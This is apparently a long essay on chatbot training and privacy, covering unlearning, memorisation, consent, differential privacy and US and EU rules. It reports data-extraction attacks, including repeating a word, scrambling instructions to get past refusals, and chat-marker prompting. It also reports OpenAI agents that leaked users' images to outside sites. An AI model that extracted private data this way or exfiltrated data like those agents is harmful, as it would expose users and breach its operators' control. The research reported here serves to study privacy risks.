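Opting out doesn't remove a person's chats from models already trained on them. A researcher can shred a questionnaire when a subject withdraws from a study, but a company has no equally simple way to remove a person's chats from a trained model.

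"Unlearning" means trying to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model. The only sure method is to retrain the model without the data, which is far too expensive to do for each request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a cheaper method. A developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each part and combines their predictions. To remove one conversation, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on it, using a twentieth of the data. This works for some simpler systems, but a chatbot owes much of its ability to being one large model trained on all the data, and 20 models each trained on a twentieth of the text would be much worse.

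Other methods adjust the finished model by training it to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while also training it on other material so that it keeps its general skills. This takes fairly little computation and can stop a model from repeating a passage in normal use, but the information often remains in the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested models after unlearning, both before and after rounding off their internal numbers, a routine way to save memory. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general skills, the models retained 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.

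Unlearning is therefore useful for suppressing a known passage, such as somebody's phone number, but it can't yet remove a conversation as completely as shredding destroys a questionnaire. A company could make a more modest promise to leave the conversation out of all new training and to retire, by a set date, every model trained on it. This is realistic because companies release new models often. The removal would still be incomplete if the company had trained the new models on the old ones' answers.

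### Medical questions and contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) argues that people expect information to flow, but only in ways that fit the setting where they shared it. A flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of that setting. This is a better account than the view, held by many people, that private information is information nobody else knows. On that view, Maya's epilepsy stopped being private when her mother typed it.

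Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by specifying five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes between them. Suppose Maya's mother asks whether Maya's new epilepsy tablets could be making her tired.

| | Asking a doctor | Asking a chatbot that trains on chats |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Maya | Maya |
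| Sender | Her mother | Her mother |
| Recipient | The doctor and clinic staff | The company, possibly its reviewers, and the developers of later models |
| Information | Symptoms and medicines | Symptoms and medicines, with anything else in the chat |
| Terms | In confidence, for Maya's care | For an answer, and for training unless someone switches it off |

The same question reaches different people on different terms. Maya's mother probably expects terms like the doctor's, because she is asking for the same kind of help. Removing Maya's name makes the information harder to trace back to her, but it is still shared with people and for a purpose that her mother didn't have in mind.

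Chatbots are too new to have settled norms, so someone could argue that a chatbot is more like a search engine than a doctor, and that people already know technology companies collect data. For new technologies, Nissenbaum asks whether a flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. Medicine depends on patients speaking frankly, and they will hold back if they can't trust the listener. OpenAI tells users not to enter sensitive information they wouldn't want reviewed or used. That is sound advice, but someone who follows it can't get a useful answer about epilepsy tablets.

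Contextual integrity doesn't rule out training on medical questions. Hospitals use patients' records for teaching and research, and most people accept this because doctors have a duty of confidentiality and committees review the research. A chatbot company could adopt similar safeguards, for example by training on health questions only in reviewed projects that users have joined.

### Memorisation and extraction

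People who worry about training often imagine that the model will repeat their words to a stranger. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation from extraction, which this worry combines. A model has memorised a passage if its internal numbers store the passage in some form. Someone extracts the passage by getting the model to reproduce it. Models also memorise passages that nobody manages to extract.

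In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues picked 1,800 passages of GPT-2's output that they suspected were memorised and confirmed that 604 came from its training data, including some that contained private individuals' contact details. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) summarises later findings that memorisation increases with model size, the number of times a passage appears in the training data, and the amount of the passage that the prompt supplies. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported extracting more than 10,000 training passages from ChatGPT for about $200, mainly by telling it to repeat a single word forever.

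Newer commercial models have more safeguards, but they can still leak text from their training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, gave four models the opening of a book and asked them to continue it word for word. They extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused it, so the researchers sent scrambled versions of the instruction, 258 to Claude and 5,179 to GPT-4.1. Harry Potter was an extreme case, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less.

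*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) made a larger claim, reporting that commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training on other books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at each excerpt, with prompts that contained detailed summaries of the text. The usual minimum for a match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. He accepts the paper's finding that models also reproduced genuine passages hundreds of words long. His objection to the 85–90% figure is convincing, because a good model will match many five-word phrases by chance.

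*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a short match wrongly suggests memorisation. The researchers gave an open model the start of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of passages it had trained on and 1.84% of comparable passages it had never seen, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was correct guessing.

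A minimum of 37 words suits books but not secrets, since "Maya has epilepsy" is only three words long. Cooper and colleagues' method can handle short passages by comparing probabilities. A tester would write, say, 99 similar sentences about other girls that the model had never seen, and compare the probability that the model gives to each with the probability it gives to the sentence about Maya:

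p = (1 + number of comparison sentences scoring at least as high) / (number of comparison sentences + 1)

If none of the 99 scores as high, p is 1/100. The tester can say that the model memorised the sentence, with at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, provided that the comparison sentences are similar. If the test doesn't detect memorisation, the model may still have memorised the sentence, which is one reason it's hard to verify unlearning. Detecting memorisation also doesn't show that anyone could extract the sentence. Cooper and colleagues found book passages that a model had memorised but would almost never produce, however many times someone asked.

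None of these studies measured how often commercial models repeat users' chats. The risk for a single chat is probably much lower than for Harry Potter, which appears online in many copies. It isn't zero, because companies may use selected chats in post-training, and *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that people can recover post-training data from models whose weights are public. They prompt the model with the hidden markers that normally open a turn in a chat. Some of the recovered text kept the structure of the original but not its exact wording, so a search for exact matches would have missed it. The same attack is harder on closed models because their makers control those markers.

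### The leak of ChatGPT users' images

User data can leak from a training system without a model memorising it. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, had sent data from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports 53 instances in which agents posted images that people had uploaded to ChatGPT. The links were not publicly listed, and OpenAI had most of the images removed. *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that the vast majority of the data sent out didn't come from users.

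The agents could reach the images only after OpenAI had selected them as eligible training data, so turning training off would have protected these users. OpenAI's business customers had training turned off by default.

Before using such data, OpenAI removes account details and then filters out names, contact details and account numbers, as Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*. As a result, OpenAI says it can't link the leaked images back to accounts, so it can't warn the people who uploaded them, according to the Taiwanese news report *ChatGPT用戶圖片為何外流？* (林, 2026). A company could keep a sealed list that connects training data to accounts, for emergencies only. But a thief or a court could use the list too, so it isn't obvious that users would be better off.

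Much is still unknown, including what the images showed and when the agents posted them. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that 53 could be the number of images or of users. It says these users had "agreed" to let OpenAI train on their data, whereas Mills writes that they "had not opted out". Both phrases refer to the same setting, but the second is more accurate.

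### People who never agreed, and children

Even if Maya's mother gave perfect consent, it would not cover Maya. This problem is common, because people ask chatbots about their partners, patients, tenants and colleagues. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found personally identifiable information in 48% of the translation requests it examined from WildChat. People who want a translation often paste in a letter or an email, and those usually name somebody else.

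Maya's mother shouldn't need Maya's permission to ask for advice about her. Parents discuss their children with friends and teachers all the time, and by Nissenbaum's standard this is usually fine. But Maya hasn't given permission for the chat to be reused to build a commercial product. Her mother can waive her own privacy for that use, but it's doubtful she can waive Maya's.

Maya could try to object herself. Anthropic accepts requests about personal data in its training material, but says its ability to find such data is limited because it doesn't link the data to specific individuals. It asks people who are worried about an answer to send details such as a screenshot and the prompt, so Maya would first need to discover that Claude had said something about her. A right that people can use only after they've been harmed isn't much protection, so companies should do more before training,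 such as excluding chats that discuss an identifiable person's health.

Children's own chats raise a further problem because, as King and colleagues point out, children can't legally consent to training. A thirteen-year-old is also less able to judge what she may regret at thirty. Microsoft's rule of not training on under-18s' chats is simple and seems right as a default, but it means models learn less about how teenagers ask for help. A company could fill that gap with studies that require consent from both the teenager and a parent.

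### Payment, a say, and the value of one person's data

Someone who freely agreed to let a company train on her conversations may still feel that she deserves a share of the proceeds. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that technology companies treat data as a by-product of using their services, when they should treat it as work. The comparison is strongest for ratings and corrections. When Maya's mother rephrases a question and marks the better answer, she does something close to what raters are paid to do. The comparison is weaker for the question itself, which she would have typed anyway to get an answer.

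The usual reply is that one person's data adds almost nothing. This is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. Suppose 100 million people's chats are worth $1 billion a year to a company, and that each doubling of the number of people adds the same amount of value:

value of n people's data = $1 billion × ln(n) / ln(100 million)

Suppose the conversations of 100 million people are worth $1 billion to a company that trains on them. If one person leaves, the company loses about 54 cents. Paying everyone 54 cents would cost $54 million, and the company would keep the other $946 million. No one person contributed that remainder, but it wouldn't exist without the group. Dividing the whole value equally would give each person $10. These figures are invented, but the two methods give different answers whenever extra data brings diminishing returns.

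Paying users for their chats would give each person little money. The company also deserves credit for turning the chats into something valuable, and users get part of the return through better answers. Users therefore have a stronger claim to a say in how the company uses their data than to payment. One vote almost never decides an election, but few people think this makes it acceptable to take votes away. Users could similarly have a say in whether the company trains on health questions, or how long it keeps their chats, without anyone working out what each chat is worth.

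### Opt-in, payment and data trusts

Asking for consent first is the simplest alternative. Companies would lose data, but they could probably still train their models. If only 1% of ChatGPT's 700 million users in August 2025 had opted in, OpenAI could have drawn on the chats of seven million people. By comparison, the WildChat experiment used 14,000 conversations. The more serious problem is that volunteers may differ from everyone else, which would bias the model as unequal opt-outs do. A company can reduce that bias with reweighting and paid panels, but it can't fairly fix it by enrolling people who didn't want to take part.

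Paying people for their conversations would attract contributors who wouldn't share them for free. It would also attract fraud, since anyone could have one chatbot hold thousands of conversations with another. To prevent this, a company would have to verify people's identities, which means collecting more personal data. Payment may also persuade mainly poorer people to give up their privacy. It is most suitable when a company wants something specific, such as conversations in a language with little online text, and can explain the job and pay properly for it.

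*Bottom-up Data Trusts* (Delacroix and Lawrence, 2019) proposes that people pool their legal rights over their data. Trustees with a duty to act in the members' interests would then negotiate with companies for them. The trustees could read the six policy documents that members don't have time for and demand, say, a limit on human review. Members who disliked the trustees' choices could move to another trust.

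A trust would have limited bargaining power for the same reason that individuals have little. If half of the 100 million users left together, the company in the example would lose only $38 million, or about 4% of the value. A trust would have more power if it represented people whose data is hard to replace, such as speakers of a small language or specialist nurses. For ordinary users, its most effective option might be to threaten to take their business elsewhere.

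### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a technical way of limiting what anyone can learn about one person from a dataset or a model. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2006) introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set of results S:

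P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, one person's data makes no difference to the result, so nobody can learn anything from the data. As ε grows, the result can depend more on any one person's data.

In a survey about epilepsy, for example, each person secretly tosses a coin and answers truthfully if it lands heads. If it lands tails, she tosses again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with epilepsy says "yes" 75% of the time and someone without it 25% of the time. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln(3), or about 1.1. If 1% of the population has epilepsy, an insurer who sees a "yes" should raise its estimate for that person only from 1% to about 3%.

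The researchers can still estimate the total. Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 have epilepsy. About 300 will say "yes", and about 250 of those answers come from the second coin. The other 50 come from the half of the group who answered truthfully, so the researchers double that number and get 100. The coins make the estimate less accurate, typically by about 27 people in either direction. With a million people, of whom 100,000 have epilepsy, the typical error would be about 870, or less than 1% of the true figure.

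To train a model with differential privacy, engineers limit how much any one example can change the model's internal numbers and add random noise to each change. Quality has dropped considerably as a result. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a small language model trained from the start with differential privacy at an ε of at most 2, and judged it about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Its guarantee covered each passage of 1,024 tokens rather than each person, so someone whose chats filled hundreds of passages would have had weaker protection. A company would probably lose less quality by training on public text in the usual way and applying differential privacy only to users' chats.

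Differential privacy protects people from what a finished model might reveal. It doesn't protect the stored chats, and it wouldn't have stopped OpenAI's agents from posting images. It can also conflict with impartiality, because the noise it adds during training hides rare patterns more than common ones. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that models lost more accuracy on groups with little data. A chatbot trained with this noise might protect Maya well but learn less about what people with epilepsy need.

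## What governments require

Some companies will adopt protections like these voluntarily, but others will wait until a law or a large customer requires them. The US government has acted mainly as a customer, setting terms for the AI models it buys. The European Union relies more on laws that bind every company, including a data protection law that predates ChatGPT.

### The US order on "woke AI"

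On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which covers the large language models that federal agencies buy. Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market but is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology.

He gave three examples and linked them to "diversity, equity, and inclusion", or DEI. One model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures. Another refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. A third told a user not to "misgender" anyone, even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. These are different faults. The pictures were inaccurate, the refusal was the kind of unequal help that can be found with mirrored requests, and the advice was a bad moral judgement.

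Under the order, agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, to prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

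The word "intentionally" means that this ban mainly concerns the developer's aim. Suppose a model favours letting sixteen-year-olds vote because its raters happened to like such answers. Nobody encoded that view on purpose, so the developer hasn't broken the ban, however strong the slant. If the developer had told its raters to reward those answers, it would have broken the ban even if the slant were weaker.

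Developers can more easily promise not to slant a model deliberately than promise that it will have no slant. But outsiders rarely know what a developer intended, and much of the slant researchers have found isn't known to be deliberate. For example, reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones still tended to score left-leaning statements higher. The truth-seeking principle is broader in one respect, because a developer can breach it by accident if the model gets facts wrong.

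The exceptions narrow the ban further. An official can get a speech in favour of a policy by asking for one, because the user prompted the judgment. Trump also told the White House budget office to let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. A vendor could therefore argue that a deliberate lean is acceptable if users can easily find out about it, which is close to what Fisher and colleagues call system transparency. An agency could reply that the model still isn't a neutral tool, and the order doesn't settle who is right.

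### What vendors must hand over

The budget office's guidance, memorandum M-26-04, followed on 11 December 2025. In the memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, the office's director, Vought (2025), restated the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". The memo covers models inside other software as well as stand-alone chatbots. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. Agencies don't have to apply them to free open-source models. The memo expires after two years unless the director extends it.

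Every vendor of a language model must supply at least four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses of the model
- a summary of the model, the system or its data, often covering training, known risks and test scores
- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for system prompts, content filters, changes a reseller has made, and bias test results, including those from paired political prompts. It can also ask what training took place outside the United States and whether the developer changed the model to comply with another government's rules.

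Most large developers already publish most of the minimum documents, and a tutorial shows very little about political slant. Hickok (2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need only modify those contracts "to the extent practicable", although they should do so before extending them. A light minimum makes sense for some products, and Vought notes that neutrality matters less in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. For a chatbot that answers the public's questions, the optional bias tests would be much more useful than the required documents.

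Vought also tells agencies to make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment. An agency can then end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a breach. Under Trump's order, the agency must first give the vendor a reasonable time to fix the problem, but if the agency ends the contract, the vendor pays for removing the system.

Agencies can turn the same principles into quite different contract terms. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) contains a clause under which a system must not "systematically favor or disfavor" any party, ideology or viewpoint by default, whether intentionally or not. Contractors must test for slant, retest every year and fix any material bias at their own expense, and the department can withhold payment if they don't.

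This standard is better for users, who get the same slanted answer whether or not anyone intended the slant. Taken literally, though, it goes too far, because a truthful model has to disfavour some viewpoints, such as the view that vaccines contain microchips. The clause also requires factual accuracy, so a sensible official would read the two duties together, but a contractor who fears losing payment might choose false balance as safer. The department has so far excluded its management and operating contracts, under which contractors run most of its national laboratories.

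### How contractors changed the procurement clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, published drafts of a new AI clause in March and June 2026. The March draft named DEI as a dogma that models must not favour, and the June draft dropped the reference, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explain in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. According to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), the June wording was aimed at developers who intentionally embed ideological judgments through their choice of data, fine-tuning or system prompts.

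GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. Many contractors sell products built on other companies' models, and they objected to answering for choices they hadn't made. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a coalition of contractors that said its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which supplies a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how someone else's model behaves. Nvidia objected that the draft would also have imposed duties on the publishers of open models, who may have no contract with the government and never handle its data.

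The evidence on slant supports the coalition's point. The same model can show a different slant when a tester rewords a question or changes the language, so no vendor, including the company that trained the model, could honestly guarantee neutrality. But a reseller can still test several models, choose among them and disclose the results, which is a reason to require effort and evidence from resellers instead of a guarantee.

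GSA's final clause took effect on 19 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. Subcontractors have duties only if they handle government data. If the government ends an order because of a contractor's fault, the contractor owes at most 25% of the order's value for removing the system.

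PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, had also asked for a phased start and narrower government rights over data. Other companies had wanted GSA to drop the clause, and Palantir argued that the agency had no authority to impose it.

The government gained more power over contractors even as their duty became milder. Officials may run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else the government chooses. They may also suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. A contractor can make every reasonable effort and still lose business because an official dislikes a model's answers. This risk may influence how companies train their models more than the wording of the duty.

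Some of the new testing rights are useful regardless of politics. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains that the government may run its own benchmarks on the system with the settings and prompts its staff use, which outside researchers often can't do. A contractor must also report a material change that weakens truthfulness or behavioural limits within seven days of identifying it. It must make reasonable efforts to give the government time to test a replacement model, at least 30 days for a major version. Seven days is slow, since a company can change a system prompt in an afternoon, but ordinary users get no such notice.

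The Pentagon took a different approach. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause came into force, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, told staff in a memo that compliance with the White House principles is mandatory and supplied templates for enforcing them. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three: a form for choosing which documents to demand, wording for invitations to bid, and wording for the contract. Each part of the department can adapt them to the risk of what it is buying. A company that sells the same model to the Pentagon and through GSA may therefore have to promise neutrality in one contract and reasonable efforts at accuracy in the other.

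### Whether a government can define neutrality

Critics of such rules argue that a state takes a side when it defines neutrality, because it has to decide which ideas count as ideology. This criticism applies easily to Trump's order, which calls DEI one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and names no conservative equivalent. The order's description of DEI includes concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Social scientists disagree about how well the evidence supports claims about these concepts, but those claims are partly factual, and a truthful model should be able to discuss them.

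A rule has neutrality of justification if the reasons for it are ones that citizens of any party can accept. Accuracy is such a reason, so M-26-04 could pass this test if it stood alone. The order it implements could not, because part of its stated purpose is to oppose one particular set of ideas.

Governments have a good reason to set conditions on the models they buy. An agency that answers questions from the public serves voters of every party, and it has to buy some model. If it sets no conditions, it accepts whatever leanings the company left in the model, which would also favour somebody. This justifies having a rule, but not letting officials decide case by case what is ideological.

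That discretion worries several people who commented on GSA's drafts. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who supports testing models for bias but doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears it could become code for content officials have decided to reject. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another advocacy group, thinks an administration could still use the clause to push a political agenda, though he considers the final version much less open to abuse than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law, welcomed the cuts because she thinks the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. Contractors must still supply, on request, documents and testing methods tied to the principles.

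A rule like this should still be acceptable to its supporters after they lose an election. A later administration could use the same wording to reject a model that gave the case for strict border controls without being asked. An agency could reduce this risk by publishing its test questions after each test, pairing every request with an equivalent one from the opposing political side, and having people from both parties judge a sample of the answers. The agency would still have to choose the topics, but companies and voters could see how it had applied the standard.

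### The EU's duty to look for bias in data

The EU's AI Act treats bias mainly as a source of harm to people, and has no comparable rules on political ideology. Developers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess who should get credit, will have to examine their training and testing data for biases that are likely to damage health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. They will then have to take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

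Developers have this duty even if they didn't mean to exclude anyone. If a hiring model's data contain few successful women, for example, the developer must check for bias. Checking may require sensitive information, since a company can't compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to each. The Act therefore allows developers to use such information, under strict safeguards, to detect and correct bias when other data wouldn't be enough.

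These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of certain regulated products. M-26-04 is due to expire on 11 December 2027.

A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because someone asks it about the voting age, although a system intended to influence how people vote can be. The European duty therefore gives job applicants more protection against unfair hiring models than the American rules do, but it does little for a reader who gets a slanted essay.

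### The three steps of "legitimate interests"

European law offers much more to people worried about how their conversations are used. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use personal data. Another basis, legitimate interests, lets a company use data without asking first if it has a good enough reason and people's rights don't outweigh that reason. People can object, but they have to take the initiative, so in practice this basis often works like an opt-out.

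In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, explained in Opinion 28/2024 how this applies to AI models. A company has to pass all three steps of a test.

A company must first have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Developing a chatbot that helps users can qualify. This step is usually the easiest, though a company that said only that it wanted data for "innovation" would probably fail it.

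The training must also be necessary, which means that it serves the stated interest and that there is no less intrusive way to achieve the same thing. If a company could do as well with fewer conversations, or without personal details, it should. Necessity is harder to show because researchers improved four models in an experiment using 14,000 conversations from people who had consented. Companies could answer that volunteers are unrepresentative and that a commercial model has to handle far more kinds of request, but they would need evidence that the extra data made a difference.

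Finally, the company has to weigh its interest against the interests and rights of the people in the data. Regulators look at how sensitive the information is, how using it could affect people, and what they could reasonably expect given where they shared it and their relationship with the company. Safeguards count in the company's favour, such as removing identifying details or giving people an easy way to object well before training starts.

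Maya's mother has a strong case at this step because her conversation includes a child's medical condition and Maya has no relationship with the company. A notice in a privacy policy also doesn't prove that people expect their conversations to be used for training, since few of the chatbot users in Grosse and Ebert's survey knew that they could opt out.

She has another argument, based on the GDPR's extra protection for certain kinds of information, including health and political opinions. To use such information, a company needs an ordinary legal basis and also a specific exception, such as explicit consent or the fact that the person has plainly made the information public. Her chat about votes at sixteen mentions epilepsy and may reveal her politics, and she hasn't made either public.

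The Board also said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. A company that claims its model is anonymous must show that the chance of anyone extracting personal data from it, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant. If a company trained a model unlawfully, a regulator can order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases to erase the model. The Board didn't rule on whether any particular company passes the test, so regulators and courts have to decide case by case.

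### Meta and the Cologne court

In the best-known case so far, Meta announced in April 2025 that it would train its AI on EU adults' public posts and comments on Facebook and Instagram, and on their conversations with Meta AI. People could object by filling in a form. A consumer organisation from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop the training, which was due to start on 27 May. The court refused on 23 May.

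It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in developing its AI, and that no alternative would have been equally effective and less intrusive. In weighing the two sides, it considered it important that the posts were already public and that search engines could find them. Meta had also said it would remove details such as names and email addresses. Users had advance notice and could object or make their posts private.

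Sensitive information was harder to deal with, because people post about their friends' illnesses as well as their own. The court thought the ban on using such information about other people would apply only once the person affected asked Meta to remove it. That is practical for a company with billions of posts, but it does little for someone like Maya, who may not know that anybody has written about her.

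The ruling supports training on chatbot conversations less than it may appear to. The court made only a provisional assessment in urgent proceedings, and most of its reasoning depended on the posts being public. A woman who asks a chatbot about her daughter's tablets has not shown the question to other people, as she would knowingly do by posting it on a public Facebook page. A court applying the same three steps to private chats could reasonably reach the opposite result.

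### The Italian fine and the EU's proposed changes

In December 2024, Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, hadn't told people enough about it, had no proper system for checking users' ages, and hadn't reported a data breach in 2023. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed, and a court in Rome annulled it in March 2026. The ruling removed Europe's most prominent penalty for training a chatbot on personal data, but it doesn't decide whether such training is lawful in other countries.

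In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR meant to clarify the law, mostly in ways that would help developers. The GDPR would state explicitly that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. Companies would still have to balance those interests against people's rights, and people would gain an unconditional right to object. Another change would allow some sensitive information to remain in training data if the developer had tried to keep it out and removed what it found. If removal would take disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the model from revealing the information.

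These changes are separate from the postponement of the AI Act's duties, and both the European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to them. The unconditional right to object would benefit users. But the proposal would also make it easier to defend training by default, and a right to object would do little for people who don't know that anyone is using their data.

### What American consumers can rely on

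The United States has no general federal privacy law, so consumers' rights depend partly on where they live. California's privacy rights are among the strongest. Residents can find out what personal information a covered business holds about them, correct it and have it deleted, with exceptions. They can also stop a business from selling their information or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising, and limit some uses of sensitive information.

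None of this gives them a clear right to stop a company from training its own model on their conversations. The right to opt out of sales usually doesn't apply, because the company isn't selling the chats. California does require a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose it was collected for, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. Someone could argue that training on her medical question fails this standard, but she would have to persuade a regulator to take up the argument, whereas a European can object directly.

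In 2024, California also clarified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of producing it. This strengthens the right to deletion in principle, but methods for making a trained model unlearn data are limited.

At the federal level, the main protection is a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In February 2024, the FTC warned companies that they might be breaking the law if they collected people's data under one promise, then retroactively changed their terms to allow AI training without properly telling people. The FTC can impose serious remedies. In 2021, it required Everalbum, the maker of a photo app, to delete face-recognition models that it had developed with users' pictures.

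The warning was guidance, not a new rule. It concerned broken promises, and a company that tells people from the start that it trains on their chats hasn't broken one. The warning also doesn't clearly apply to Anthropic's 2025 change of terms, which was neither quiet nor retroactive.

### Government data and consumers' data

When the US government is the user, it asks for much stronger protections. The June draft of GSA's clause barred contractors from using government data to train, fine-tune or improve a language model, according to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*. The law firm Alston & Bird explains that "government data" in the draft covered everything officials put into a model and everything it produced for them. The changes that Will reports in the final version do not include removing the training ban. The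 Department of Energy likewise tells its contracting staff to prevent vendors from training commercial products on government data without the agency's explicit permission, whereas most consumers have to opt out of training.

The final GSA clause contains several other protections that consumers lack. The table compares them with the usual terms of consumer chatbots.

| | Federal agency under GSA's clause | Consumer with a leading chatbot |
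|---|---|---|
| Whose terms prevail | The clause overrides conflicting terms of service | The company's terms, which it can change |
| Records of how the user works | Protected if they reveal nonpublic activities or methods | The company may collect device details, location and usage |
| Deletion at the end | Data, copies, backups and fine-tuned weights, with written proof | Stored chats, with exceptions; trained models stay as they are |
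| Testing for bias | The government can test the live system | No right to test or to see results |

The first two rows draw on *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert that the law firm Wiley published in October 2026. The protection for usage records matters because a pattern of messages can be revealing even when no single message is. If an agency's staff suddenly asked hundreds of questions about one shipping company, someone who saw only the topics could guess that an investigation had begun. A person's questions about epilepsy tablets, school absences and disability benefits form a similarly revealing pattern.

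A contractor can meet the duty to delete fine-tuned weights, which Zava quotes from the clause, by training a separate copy of the model, or a small set of additional weights, for one agency and then deleting it. A company that mixes millions of people's chats into one model can't do this for each person, because companies can't reliably remove one conversation from a trained model. It could, however, train a separate set of weights on consumers' chats and replace it on a fixed schedule, leaving out the chats of people who had objected since the last version.

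Some of the difference in protection is reasonable, because government questions can expose military plans or informants, and a leak could harm many people who never used the system. But that doesn't explain why a civil servant's routine request for help with a memo should have stronger protection than a question she types at home about her child's seizures. Governments have far more bargaining power than individual users, and they have lawyers who read the terms. This probably explains more of the gap than the sensitivity of the data does.
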